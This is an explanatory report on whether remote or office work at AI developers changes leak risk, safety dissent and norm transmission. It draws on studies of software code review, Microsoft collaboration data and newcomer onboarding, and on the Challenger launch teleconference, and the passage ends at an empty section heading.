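# Remote and Co-located Work at AI Developers: Effects on Safety Culture and Leak Risk

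## What location could change at an AI developer

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI. A co-located team at one of these companies shares a building and can meet without arranging a call. Remote staff work away from the company's premises, usually at home, and hybrid staff split the week between the office and elsewhere. A distributed team has members at different sites, whether offices or homes.

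Where people work could affect both the chance that an AI developer's secrets leak and the chance that a safety warning reaches someone who can act on it. The stakes are unusually high because a researcher may know things that a rival firm or a foreign government would pay a great deal for, and may also be one of the few people able to see that a new model is unsafe to release. Nobody appears to have measured either effect at an AI developer. The nearest evidence comes from other workplaces and from particular incidents, and in most of it location changed along with something else, such as monitoring, access rights, management or the kind of people doing the work.

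### What a developer has to protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Algorithmic insights are techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, such as a change to the training method that saves computing power. Developers also guard unreleased plans, including launch dates, product designs and deals. Most of these stop being sensitive once they are announced.

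Location matters differently for weights and for insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, points out that a company can keep weights in one place and guard that place. The weights are normally stored on servers in a data centre, so an engineer in the office reaches them over a network, much as an engineer at home does. Their security depends on which accounts and machines may connect and whether anyone can copy the files out. A company can set the same rules for both engineers.

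Insights are harder to contain. RAND finds them spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and some can be passed on in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. If others obtain them, the developer could lose its technical lead and, in some cases, dangerous capabilities could become easier for others to reach. RAND counts 44 ways of attacking them, and its five proposed security levels include limits on remote work. But offices are also meant to help people share know-how, and when they share it freely, it reaches some who don't need it. The usual remedy is compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the information their work requires and is easier to do with document permissions than in an open-plan office.

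A leak is any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, whatever the motive. Losses of information at an AI developer fall into four kinds:

- Theft, where someone deliberately takes weights, code or know-how for their own gain, or for another company or a state.
- Accidental exposure, where someone loses a laptop, sends a file to the wrong address or talks too loudly on a train.
- Press leaks, where a member of staff passes a journalist news of a coming product or a quarrel among executives.
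- Disclosures in the public interest, where a member of staff reveals a danger or a wrong that the company has hidden.

Security specialists use the term insider threat for the risk that someone with authorised access causes harm, whether intentionally, carelessly or under another's control. The term covers much theft and accidental exposure, but it fits public-interest disclosures badly because what harms the company may benefit everyone else. Press leaks and public-interest disclosures can also look the same from outside, since in both a reporter ends up with a document, and people will disagree about how to classify some cases. A fall in leaks is therefore ambiguous. A rule that reduced theft, accidental exposure, press leaks and public-interest disclosures equally would stop a thief but also silence an engineer with proof of a concealed test failure.

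### Safety culture and the ways staff object

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how an organisation treats risk in daily work. It includes written policy, but two companies with the same written policies can differ in whether anyone expects a worrying test result to delay a launch.

Safety dissent is an objection by staff to a decision they think is unsafe, raised informally or through a formal channel. For example, an engineer who thinks her team rushed a test of whether a new model could help someone build a weapon might tell her team leader over lunch or file an objection with a review committee. If she then found that a manager had altered the results, reporting that to the company's lawyers or board would be internal whistleblowing, and reporting it to a regulator, legislator or journalist would be external whistleblowing. Whistleblowing concerns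 wrongdoing rather than a judgement that colleagues may dispute in good faith, though dissent can lead to whistleblowing if managers suppress it.

Meanwhile, a recruit in his second week watches how the team leader reacts to the remark at lunch and learns whether people here raise such things. Newcomers learning what their colleagues expect and tolerate is called norm transmission.

### Opposing predictions

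For each of these outcomes there is a plausible case that shared offices help and a plausible case that they hurt.

Office colleagues may notice if someone starts staying late to copy files. But an office also puts a would-be thief within reach of other people's screens, whiteboards and unlocked machines, where coworkers are unlikely to suspect them. At home, the same person can photograph a screen unobserved, but only material that their own account can open. Software can log an account's activity from any location, so if the logs are good, location may matter little for bulk copying of files and more for the theft of ideas.

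Accidental leaks also happen in both places. People who work at home may live with someone who works for a rival firm, or take calls where strangers can hear. In offices, employees and visitors overhear discussions of projects they don't work on. Remote teams also write down much of what an office team would say aloud, and anyone who can open a written message can forward it in full.

Press leaks probably depend on how loyal staff are and how much they know. Staff who eat together may feel that leaking betrays their friends, but they also hear more gossip worth leaking. Staff who rarely meet their colleagues may feel less loyal to them, and can call a reporter privately from home.

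The two predictions conflict most over safety dissent. Many doubts begin half-formed, and a person who would never book a meeting about one may mention it to a colleague on the way to the coffee machine. Remote work removes most of those chances. But the doubter also wants those colleagues' good opinion, and a doubt can feel foolish in a room full of people eager to launch. Remote work may reduce that pressure. A written objection also leaves a record, which makes it harder for managers to ignore and riskier for the sender.

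To blow the whistle, employees have to notice wrongdoing and be willing to report it. Working in an office plausibly helps them notice it, since they witness more and can ask a trusted colleague whether something is as bad as it seems. Working from home may make them more willing to report it, because they can reread documents and talk to a lawyer in private, away from the manager they would be accusing. Location could also affect internal and external reports differently, since staff who have lost touch with anyone inside the company who might listen could go to a regulator or a journalist first.

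Newcomers should learn a team's norms faster in a shared office, where they can see who locks a screen before lunch and whether the person who delayed a launch still gets good projects. They should also pick up bad habits faster. If senior staff skip a security step because it is a nuisance, recruits who sit beside them will soon skip it too, while a remote recruit who has only read the rule may still follow it. Co-location should therefore strengthen whatever culture a team already has.

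### Two arguments against remote work

The best-known complaint about AI researchers working outside the office came in June 2024 from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies. Gladstone had looked into security at leading developers in coordination with the State Department, and had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. The firm also learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Harris's brother Edouard, the firm's technology chief, described a security official at one developer who saw no sign of Chinese theft because no Chinese model had yet matched the company's own. The brothers objected that thieves have no reason to advertise what they took.

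This is thin evidence about location. The insiders are unnamed, and Gladstone AI, to protect its sources, would not say which company had which problem. The anecdote about the security official reached the newspaper third-hand. Harris did not say how many people worked in cafés, and he did not link any loss to the practice. The State Department said that the firm's assessment did not necessarily represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The evidence is also two years old, and practice may have changed a good deal since.

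Harris spoke of people taking laptops "down the street", which suggests they had an office and left it. Requiring five days of attendance would not have stopped them, but restricting which work may leave the building on a laptop would have, and that rule would also have covered people at home. His complaint is mostly about devices and supervision. The official's reasoning about China was a failure of judgement that could occur in an office or at home.

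The other argument, from online discussion of insider threat at AI developers, is about people more than equipment. Screening at recruitment catches few dangerous insiders, because applicants hide the traits that would give them away. Companies therefore have to rely on noticing later changes, such as debts, a divorce, heavy drinking or strange working hours, and people who work together are best able to notice them. On this view, a company should make it normal to speak up about a colleague in trouble and should respond mostly with help, since carelessness causes more incidents than malice does. It should also cut back on contractors and remote work where it can, because people with little direct contact with the company's culture are more likely to act against it.

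The first half of that argument is persuasive. The step to remote work is weaker, because people can work together without sharing a building. Two engineers who spend three hours a day on a call may know each other's moods better than two strangers on the same floor. Noticing a problem also helps only if someone reports it, and people hesitate to report a colleague because it feels like informing on a friend. That reluctance could well be stronger among people who see each other every day. The argument also lacks figures comparing insider incidents among remote and office staff.

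### What the developers currently require

Job advertisements are the most direct public record of developers' office rules, and they show that the rules vary by role as much as by company. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager* advertisement, for a post embedded with research teams in San Francisco, sets three office days a week. OpenAI asks for five for a job managing workplaces in the same city. The recruitment site Inference Jobs has listed an OpenAI product manager's post as remote within California. Outsiders face a stricter arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, provides for a secure on-site environment in which groups such as Apollo Research and METR examine its models.

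Anthropic comes closest of the five to hiring remotely. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), an advertisement from August, is labelled "Remote-Friendly (Travel-Required)" and states the company's general rule that all staff should be in an office at least 25% of the time, with some roles needing more. Another Anthropic post, which involves work with the sales teams, requires at least two days a week in San Francisco. The job site 4 Day Week quotes the company as saying that most staff live in the Bay Area and come in regularly, while some live further away and come in for one week a month. A quarter of the time can therefore mean a little over one day every week or one full week after three weeks away, which are very different experiences for a recruit learning a team's habits.

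Engineers at SpaceXAI appear to work from the office five days a week, with some flexibility, but the company's job advertisements are inconsistent. (Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported in October that Musk would rename the company SpaceXSI.) The strictest, SpaceXAI's *HR Business Partner* (2026), a June advertisement for a personnel post in Palo Alto, rules out both remote and hybrid work. An engineering advertisement that Inference Jobs reposted from the company when it was still called xAI describes a team that usually works from the office five days a week, with days at home when required. The recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle lists a post at the company with two to five office days. SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an engineering advertisement that the company updated in August, gives the location as Palo Alto but sets no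 number of office days.

Google DeepMind describes its own arrangement as a flexible mix of in-office and remote working, without giving a number of days. In 2025 its parent, Google, tightened a perk that lets employees work away from their assigned office for four weeks a year, but Fortune (2025) reported that it had not required five days a week in the office. Meta has required three days a week since 2023. Its subsidiary Instagram ordered US staff back for five days a week from February 2026, a rule that does not apply to Meta's other divisions (Shibu, 2025, *Instagram Announces One of the Strictest Return-to-Office Policies in Tech*). The head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, gave creativity and collaboration as his reasons, not security.

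A job advertisement shows the attendance a company asks for in one role, which may differ from actual attendance. Even with perfect attendance figures, comparing leaks at SpaceXAI and Anthropic would provide little evidence about the effect of working in an office, because the companies also differ in management, size, pay, secrecy and almost everything else that might cause a leak.

### How to separate location from everything else

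Difference-in-differences addresses part of this problem by comparing how an outcome changed in an affected group with how it changed in a less affected one. For example, a developer might send its product teams home, keep its research teams in the office, and count the safety concerns staff raise per 100 people in the three months before the move and the three months after.

| | Before | After | Change |
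|---|---|---|---|
| Product teams (went home) | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Research teams (stayed) | 18 | 16 | −2 |

Looking only at the product teams, one would blame remote work for a fall of 6. But concerns also fell by 2 among people who never moved, perhaps because a busy launch had ended. The estimate for the move itself is the difference between the two changes:

(14 − 20) − (16 − 18) = −6 + 2 = −4

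Comparing the two groups only after the move would mislead in the other direction, giving a gap of 2, because the product teams started out higher.

The estimate of −4 assumes what researchers call parallel trends, meaning that without the move, both groups would have changed by the same amount. This cannot be confirmed from four numbers. Researchers usually check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier periods, which helps but does not prove that they would have done so in the period being studied. The assumption fails if something else affects only one group at the same time. If the developer had installed monitoring software on the product teams' laptops in the week they left, the −4 would combine the effects of distance and surveillance. The method also does not explain the fall. There may have been fewer problems, or people may have noticed fewer, or reported fewer of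 those they noticed.

Even when every office closes at once, researchers can use a less affected team as the comparison group. For example, a team already split between two buildings loses less contact than a team that used to share one room.

A second obstacle is selection, because people who volunteer for remote work differ from people who do not. They may have longer commutes, have children at home, be more senior or like their colleagues less. Suppose a company's veterans each raise three concerns a year and its newcomers each raise one, wherever they work. If all the veterans choose to work from home and all the newcomers work in the office, remote staff will raise three times as many concerns per person, and the company may wrongly conclude that remote work caused the difference.

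Difference-in-differences handles that case because the gap between veterans and newcomers existed before anyone moved, so the subtraction removes it. It does not correct for a change that leads people to leave the office and also affects their behavior. For example, an engineer who has fallen out with her manager may ask to work from home and stop raising concerns, but she would have stopped even if she had stayed in the office. Managers' decisions about who can work remotely can also bias the comparison. If they allow only people with non-sensitive work to work from home, remote staff will leak less because they have less sensitive information to leak.

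The cleanest way to remove self-selection is to assign remote work by lottery, but employers seldom do this. The closures of 2020 reduced self-selection by sending home millions of people who would never have volunteered, but those people were also living through a pandemic, with children out of school and jobs at risk.

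## Software engineers: how sitting together affects feedback and norms

Every office team went home when offices closed in 2020, but some teams lost much more contact than others. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) uses that difference to study software engineers at an unnamed Fortune 500 online retailer. The paper, revised in June 2026, now follows the company from mid-2019 to mid-2024, through the closures and two later orders to return to the office. The engineers build the website, the product catalogue, tools for other departments and AI features such as product recommendations.

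### Code review and the three kinds of team

Engineers at the retailer make changes to important code in a separate copy. Colleagues review each change, point out problems and suggest improvements before it joins the live code. Usually one reviewer comes from the engineer's own team and another from elsewhere in the company. Managers expect people to review when asked, but they don't reward long reviews, since anyone could pad them. In 70% of reviews, the reviewer has more experience at the company than the author, and one manager reported asking senior staff to explain their reasons so that the author learns. Code review therefore leaves a dated, written record of experienced staff telling newer staff what good work looks like.

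Before the pandemic, engineers at the headquarters belonged to one of three kinds of team:

- Co-located teams had all their desks in one building (49% of engineers).
- Two-building teams had desks in two headquarters buildings, about ten minutes' walk apart (34%).
- Long-distance teams had some members at home or in offices elsewhere (17%).

The main comparison is between teams that sat together, which lost the most contact when the offices closed, and teams split across two buildings. An engineer's type of team often depended on whether there was a free desk near the others when someone joined, so assignment was closer to random than in most research on remote work. Engineers who made internal tools were an exception, because they also wanted to sit near the people who used those tools, and the economists adjusted for the type of work.

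### Feedback fell when the offices closed

The feedback records run from August 2019 to December 2020. They cover 1,055 engineers, who made 29,809 changes to the main codebase and received 174,014 comments.

While the offices were open, engineers on co-located teams received 1.92 more comments on each change than engineers on two-building teams, an advantage of 23.9%. After the closures the advantage was 0.57 comments, or 7.1%. The difference-in-differences estimate is the change in that gap:

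0.57 − 1.92 = −1.35 comments per change, or −16.8%

When the economists also allowed for fixed differences between engineers, the estimate became −1.47 comments, or −18.3%, which is the figure they stress. These percentages are all shares of the roughly eight comments that a co-located engineer used to receive on each change. Feedback therefore fell by 18.3%, while the gap between the two kinds of team shrank by about 70%.

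Two checks make a strong case that proximity itself, rather than some other effect of the pandemic, was responsible. The whole fall in feedback to co-located teams after March 2020 came from teammates. If those teams had happened to have simpler projects that needed less comment, reviewers from other teams should also have written less. Emanuel and colleagues also found that engineers who moved between the two kinds of team received more feedback while on a co-located team, but only when the offices were open.

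Much of the lost feedback was substantive. Outside engineers rated a sample of 5,377 comments, and the researchers used the ratings to train an algorithm that scored the rest. The number of comments predicted to be helpful fell by 23%, and the number predicted to explain their reasoning fell by 21%. These figures are rough because the algorithm was right only 64% to 78% of the time on comments outside its training data.

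The result is surprising because all these comments were typed, so a reviewer at home could have written every one of them. But people who no longer sat with their teammates also wrote to them less, and authors asked 63% fewer questions about the comments they received, though they had only been asking about one question for every four changes. Talking in person seems to make people more willing to bother each other online.

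### A ten-minute walk and one distant colleague

Engineers whose teams were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart received no more feedback than those with teammates several states away.

The likely reason is how teams held their meetings. Each team met daily for ten to fifteen minutes, and few people would walk ten minutes each way for that. Most teams also followed an unwritten rule of "one Zoom, all Zoom," under which everyone joined by video if one member could not be in the room. The people who shared a room then lost the chat before and after the meeting, when many of them preferred to ask for a review.

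Even engineers who sat in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback if they had a teammate in the other building. On 16 teams that had sat together, a new hire could not get a desk near the others and had to sit in the other building. Feedback between the original colleagues, who still sat together, then fell by 1.71 comments per code change relative to 117 teams where a new hire did not change the seating arrangement. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only 16 split teams. If a distant hire made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance nearly one time in ten.

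If the effect is real, it matters to most employers, because partly remote teams are now common. Of the companies sampled in *Who "Controls" Where Work Shall be Done?* (2025), 85% had some form of hybrid work, 9% were fully remote and 6% worked only from the office. An AI developer that lets some staff live far away and come in one week a month may be changing how their office-based teammates work during the other three.

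Calling people back to the office does not restore the earlier level of in-person contact either. In 2022 the retailer encouraged two office days a week, and its engineers averaged 0.6. In 2023 it called for three days, and they averaged 1.9. Under the three-day rule, an engineer on a co-located team could expect to share the office with 27% of teammates on a typical day, compared with 13% on a long-distance team.

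### Newcomers gain and experienced engineers pay

Distance reduced feedback most for newcomers. Among engineers with less than 16 months at the company, those on co-located teams lost 2.03 more comments per change than those on two-building teams. The difference was 1.13 for longer-serving engineers. Engineers under 29 lost 2.47, and there was no detectable loss among older engineers.

Women lost 3.71 comments per change and men lost 1.01, partly because women on co-located teams received comments from about 15% fewer people after the closures, while men's number of reviewers hardly changed. Emanuel and colleagues conclude that women were more reluctant to ask for feedback remotely. Someone with a half-formed worry about safety also has to decide whom to ask, so remote work may discourage some people much more than others from raising doubts.

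The evidence on code quality comes from the return to the office. By then the retailer had moved its headquarters into one building, so the comparison is between co-located and long-distance teams. During the closures and under the two-day rule, the two groups wrote code of similar quality. Under the three-day rule, engineers on co-located teams were 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug so serious that colleagues immediately undid the whole change. Such bugs occurred in 3.5% of changes. They were also 2.2 points less likely to add files that someone deleted within six months, which happened in about 15% of changes. The improvement was larger for newcomers, at 2.7 points for bugs.

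This comparison is weaker than the one around the closures. Engineers on long-distance teams were older and had been at the company longer, and a deleted file may only mean that managers dropped a feature. But differences between the engineers would not easily explain why the gap appeared only when they began to spend substantial time together. A bigger limitation is that the feedback records stop in December 2020. Nobody can check whether comments recovered when the offices reopened, or whether the comments caused the improvement in the code.

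Some of the benefit lasted after people began working remotely. During the closures, engineers who had been on co-located teams were 3.1 points less likely to introduce serious bugs than former members of two-building teams. The longer they had spent on a co-located team, the better their code. This is the study's closest evidence of norm transmission, since habits that people picked up beside their colleagues seem to have lasted after they were separated. But the quality records begin only in December 2020, so the researchers could not tell whether these engineers already wrote better code when they were hired.

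Giving feedback to juniors took up experienced engineers' time. Before the closures, senior engineers on co-located teams completed 0.76 fewer changes a month than those on two-building teams, and most of that difference disappeared once they stopped sitting with their juniors. Under the three-day rule, engineers on co-located teams completed 0.91 (11.7%) fewer changes a month than those on long-distance teams, and the shortfall was again among experienced engineers. When the researchers presented their findings at the company, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

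That lost output would be a serious problem for an AI developer racing to release a model, because its most experienced researchers are the people it can least spare. A manager who let them work undisturbed at home would see more output straight away, while any harm to the recruits' judgement would take longer to show.

Engineers on co-located teams were also more likely to leave for other firms, which matters for leak risk. During the closures, other firms hired away 1.2% of them each month, compared with 0.9% of engineers on two-building teams. By the end, almost a quarter of the co-located group had left for better jobs, compared with a sixth of the two-building group. Emanuel and colleagues attribute the difference to better training, and the engineers took with them mostly general skill, which they had every right to use. At an AI developer, general skill is harder to separate from confidential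 knowledge. When a senior researcher explains to a recruit why one training method beats another, the explanation may itself be an algorithmic insight that the recruit will still know at the next job.

### Microsoft: less contact between groups

The retailer study covers what happens within a team, but a safety warning often has to go further, for example from the engineers who ran a test to the lawyers or executives who can stop a launch. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, by Yang, Holtz and colleagues, examined contact across a whole company, using Microsoft's decision to send its staff home in March 2020.

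*The Effects of Remote Work* (Holtz, 2021) uses anonymised records of the emails, calendars, messages, calls and working hours of 61,182 US employees from December 2019 to June 2020. The records exclude some senior leaders and the teams that routinely handled particularly sensitive data. This exclusion is a limitation here, because the counterparts of those people at an AI developer matter most, both for leaks and for decisions about safety.

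Before the order, 18% of the company's employees worked from home. The researchers used them as the less affected group in a difference-in-differences comparison with people who had just left the office. They also compared employees whose collaborators were mostly remote before the order with those whose collaborators were mostly in the office, to separate the effect of a person's own location from that of their colleagues' locations.

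*The Future of Information Work*, an article by members of the research team, gives the main results:

| Measure of contact | Effect of remote work |
|---|---|
| Number of other business groups a person was connected to | −7% |
| Share of collaboration time spent with people in those groups | −26% |
| Number of ties that bridged separate working groups | −9% |
| Share of collaboration time spent on those bridging ties | −41% |
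| Share of time spent with weak ties (people one works with only a little) | −32% |

People kept most of their contacts in other groups but spent much less time with them. They also took on fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. Within each group, people became more closely connected. This is compatible with the fall in feedback within teams at the retailer, because the two studies measured different things. Colleagues can spend more of their time with one another and still ask fewer questions about each other's work.

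The loss of contact between groups could help or harm an AI developer. An engineer who distrusts a test result may no longer know anyone in the group that decides on the launch, but an engineer who wants to steal another team's methods also has fewer acquaintances to ask for details. Compartmentalisation is meant to limit what such a thief can learn, and a company that does it carefully can still let staff raise warnings across teams. Remote work reduces contact regardless of its purpose. It also doesn't change who has permission to open a file, so a thief with broad access would lose little. The researchers measured how much people communicated, not what they talked about, so it is unclear whether the lost conversations would have carried any warnings or secrets.

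Remote work also increased email and instant messaging, and reduced total time in meetings and calls by 5%. This supports the prediction that remote teams leave more text that someone could forward, even if their engineers comment less on one another's code.

The Microsoft findings on partly remote teams match those from the retailer's 16 teams and cover far more people. Yang and colleagues found that having remote colleagues contributed as much to many of the effects as being remote oneself. Someone who returns to the office while half the team stays at home should therefore expect to regain only part of their earlier contact with colleagues. Holtz suggests that companies bring whole teams in on the same days. That is a sensible inference, but the researchers observed only full-time remote work during the first few months of the pandemic.

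### How remote newcomers settle in

More recent research has followed newcomers for longer, though it mostly tracks whether they stay. *A Wave of Resignations in the Aftermath of Remote Onboarding* (Šmite, Zieris and Damm, 2025) uses personnel records from 2016 to 2025 at the Swedish operations of Ericsson, the telecommunications company. It compares people who joined between January 2020 and August 2021, and learned the job at least partly from home, with pre-pandemic recruits. The remote starters were less likely to resign in their first six months. Between six months and three years after joining, they resigned at 1.8 times the rate of the earlier recruits at the same stage, and after three years there was no difference.

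The researchers believe that employees who started remotely never became attached to the company. Employees hired after the offices reopened, when hybrid work was normal, resigned at about the same rate as those hired before the pandemic, which suggests that some time in the office is enough to form that attachment.

The job market is a serious rival explanation. The remote starters' period of higher resignations coincided with the peak in vacancies at Swedish technology firms, between late 2021 and the autumn of 2022. Šmite and colleagues reply that resignations settled down before vacancies declined. But they compared people at the same length of service, which those people had reached in different years, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the job market from the effect of how people started. They also had no record of how each person was trained, and inferred it from the start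 date.

Resignations are an indirect sign of how well a team passes on its norms, since a recruit may understand the norms perfectly and leave because of them. The finding still matters in the longer term, because people who leave within three years never become the veterans who teach later recruits.

For *Imprinting Interrupted?* (2022), Bankins, Kalfa and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had started new jobs during the pandemic. Those who worked mostly online had fewer chances to shadow colleagues or get to know them, and felt less connected to their new workplace. The effect was milder where the employer had invested in technology or the recruit had worked remotely before. The study had no comparison group of people who started in an office, some of whom presumably also felt lost. In another set of interviews, *Social employee well-being challenges of academics in the hybrid work environment*,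 a lecturer who joined a university in 2020 recalled that for a long time he knew none of his colleagues, which would make it hard to ask them what they would tolerate.

AI tools may since have changed how newcomers learn in both settings. *The effects of newcomers' AI use on organizational identification* notes that many recruits now use such tools from the start and that researchers know little about how this affects their integration. A recruit who takes every question to an AI model learns little about what teammates think, even when sitting beside them. If that has become common, the retailer's feedback records from 2019 and 2020 may overstate how much a shared office helps a newcomer today.

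### From code comments to safety norms

Neither the retailer study nor the Microsoft study measured safety. The retailer's results are still relevant because both code review and safety culture work partly by teaching people what their colleagues care about. When a reviewer sends back a change because its author did not test it properly, the author learns that testing matters to the team. At an AI developer, the missing test might check whether a model helps with building a weapon. If reviewers in a shared office write more comments and explain them better, recruits there should learn sooner that such tests matter.

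But reviewers pass on whatever standards they hold. A senior engineer might tell a recruit that the weapons test can wait until after the launch, and carefully explain why. The retailer study's algorithm might well have rated that comment as helpful, well reasoned and easy to act on. Misconduct can also spread between colleagues who share an office.

Raising a safety objection is also harder than reviewing code. A code reviewer has been asked to comment and usually knows more than the author, whereas an engineer who objects to a launch is often junior to the people who want it and has not been asked for an opinion. The closest thing in either study to junior engineers speaking up is the follow-up questions at the retailer. Those became less common with distance, but asking a senior colleague to explain a comment is very different from telling that colleague to stop.

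AI developers could test for themselves whether sitting together spreads review standards, since they presumably keep review records and know where people sit. They could count how often reviewers on co-located and distributed teams ask for a missing safety test, and how often the new hires they review later ask the same of others. They would also need to count how often reviewers approve code that lacks one, because proximity may spread lax standards as well as good ones.

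## The Challenger telephone conference: objecting to a launch across three sites

On the night before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, objected by telephone. They feared that the morning of 28 January 1986 would be too cold for the rockets' seals. Objecting meant contradicting NASA, a major customer. The engineers' managers supported them at first but later overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

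The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which most people call the Rogers Commission after its chairman, questioned the main participants within weeks. Its 1986 report lists 34 people on the final call:

| Site | People | Central figures |
|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol, Utah | 14 | Jerald Mason, the most senior manager; Joseph Kilminster, head of the booster programme; Robert Lund, head of engineering; Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, engineers |
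| Marshall Space Flight Center, Alabama | 15 | George Hardy, deputy head of science and engineering; Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of shuttle projects |
| Kennedy Space Center, Florida | 5 | Stanley Reinartz, manager of shuttle projects; Lawrence Mulloy, manager of the booster project; Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative |

Marshall ran the booster project for NASA, and Reinartz and Mulloy were Marshall managers who had come to Florida for the launch. McDonald was one of four Thiokol employees who sat with NASA staff that evening, two in Florida and two in Alabama.

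### The case against a cold launch

After high winds forced NASA to postpone the launch on 27 January, a NASA manager asked a Thiokol colleague at Kennedy whether the company was worried about the cold. The colleague telephoned Utah, where the company's engineers met that afternoon and found they had serious concerns.

Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between the segments of a booster. When the motor lit, pressure had to push the first ring into the gap within a fraction of a second to hold back the hot gas. Cold rubber is harder, and Boisjoly compared the problem to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. He feared that the first ring would seal late and that by then the second might not seal at all.

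His best evidence came from the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F by Thiokol's calculation. Engineers who inspected those boosters found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. The forecast for the new launch time was 26°F. Lund therefore recommended that NASA wait until the rings were at least 53°F.

People on the line pointed out that gas had also got past a ring in October 1985, at 75°F, so temperature might not be the cause. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left far more soot, which he had seen for himself. When they asked him to put a number on the danger, he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get better data on the rubber since October.

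Mulloy asked Kilminster for his recommendation, and Kilminster would not recommend a launch. Hardy, a senior NASA official, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice but would not launch against it. At about half past ten, the objection was succeeding. The engineers had spoken freely to two distant sites, and their managers had supported them.

### Half an hour on mute

Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol muted its end. Mulloy insisted that the break was the company's own idea. McDonald told the Commission that NASA had asked for a reassessment first. Both accounts could be true, since a supplier may reconsider without being ordered to when its customer is appalled.

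The break lasted about 30 minutes. Mason opened it by saying the managers had to make a decision. Thompson left his seat, walked up the table and sketched the joint again for them. He gave up when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly showed his photographs of the soot and also gave up. He recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching, but few spoke against it. Robert Ebeling, who had called the engineers together that afternoon, agreed with the two objectors but did not confront the managers. The Online Ethics Center notes that ten years later he said on television that he should have done more.

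Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. Mason, Kilminster, Lund and another vice-president made the decision without polling the engineers. They had some technical grounds, including tests Mason cited in which a ring still sealed after engineers had cut large pieces out of it. In explaining his decision to the Commission, Lund also said that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening he had found himself trying to prove that it would fail, which nobody could do.

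In *Ethical Decisions*, his later essay about the disaster, Boisjoly says the failure occurred during this private discussion. It was the only part of the evening when the objectors and the people overruling them were all in one room.

Meanwhile, McDonald was arguing with Mulloy in person in Florida. He said that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the range the motor was qualified for. After the call he objected again, also citing the ice on the launch pad and the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships. The NASA managers told him the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

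### What the other sites heard

The call resumed at about eleven. Reading from a handwritten rationale, Kilminster conceded that the cold was a concern but said that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

Boisjoly was listening, and in one sentence he could have told the people in Alabama and Florida that the engineers had not changed their minds. But he would have been contradicting his bosses in front of their customer. He testified that he had had his say and accepted the managers' right to decide.

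Little of the warning went beyond the teleconference. Around half past eleven, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, to discuss the recovery ships and the ice. They didn't mention the O-rings because Mulloy considered that question resolved at his level. At five the next morning they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, face to face, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather but that everyone now agreed there was no problem. No one told the launch director, Gene Thomas, about the warning.

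Several of these men said that fuller information would have changed their position. Thomas said he would not have launched. Lucas said he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and Rogers understood Hardy's testimony to be much the same. People have good reason to say this after a disaster, but Hardy had promised during the call to respect a refusal from Thiokol.

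### Vaughan's explanation

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces the launch decision back almost ten years and rejects the popular story that NASA managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Boosters sometimes came back damaged, and each time the engineers and managers responsible for them analysed the damage, found a local cause and declared the risk acceptable. The next, slightly worse case then looked normal. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Anyone who objected on 27 January was arguing against conclusions that the same group had reached together over many years.

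The Commission's findings fit this history. NASA had classed the joint since 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 it formally restricted launches because of seal damage, but Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row. But the Commission and Vaughan disagree about blame. The Commission criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to please a customer. Vaughan found that the NASA managers followed the agency's rules, which allowed them to keep the problem at their level.

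She uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's ordinary divisions, including hierarchy, specialisation and distance, keep people from knowing what others are doing. Engineers normally presented launch recommendations face to face. This time they used a telephone line without video, so nobody could see expressions at the other sites or tell who was absent. Once Thiokol muted the line, people in Florida and Alabama did not know that its engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites expected the launch to be stopped.

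Hardy had said he would not overrule Thiokol, but Lund and Mason recalled instead that he was appalled. If they could have seen NASA staff preparing to call off the launch, they might have felt less need to find a reason to go ahead. This is speculation, but it is the most plausible way distance could have affected the decision in Utah.

Other parts of Vaughan's account have little to do with distance. The engineers set themselves a tight deadline, divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA managers found errors in them. Some people who had useful information kept quiet because they thought others knew more or had more right to speak. After the accident, two investigators compared temperature with seal damage across all the earlier launches and found a clear link. Nobody had charted this data for the conference, although it was available that night.

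### Did distance silence the engineers?

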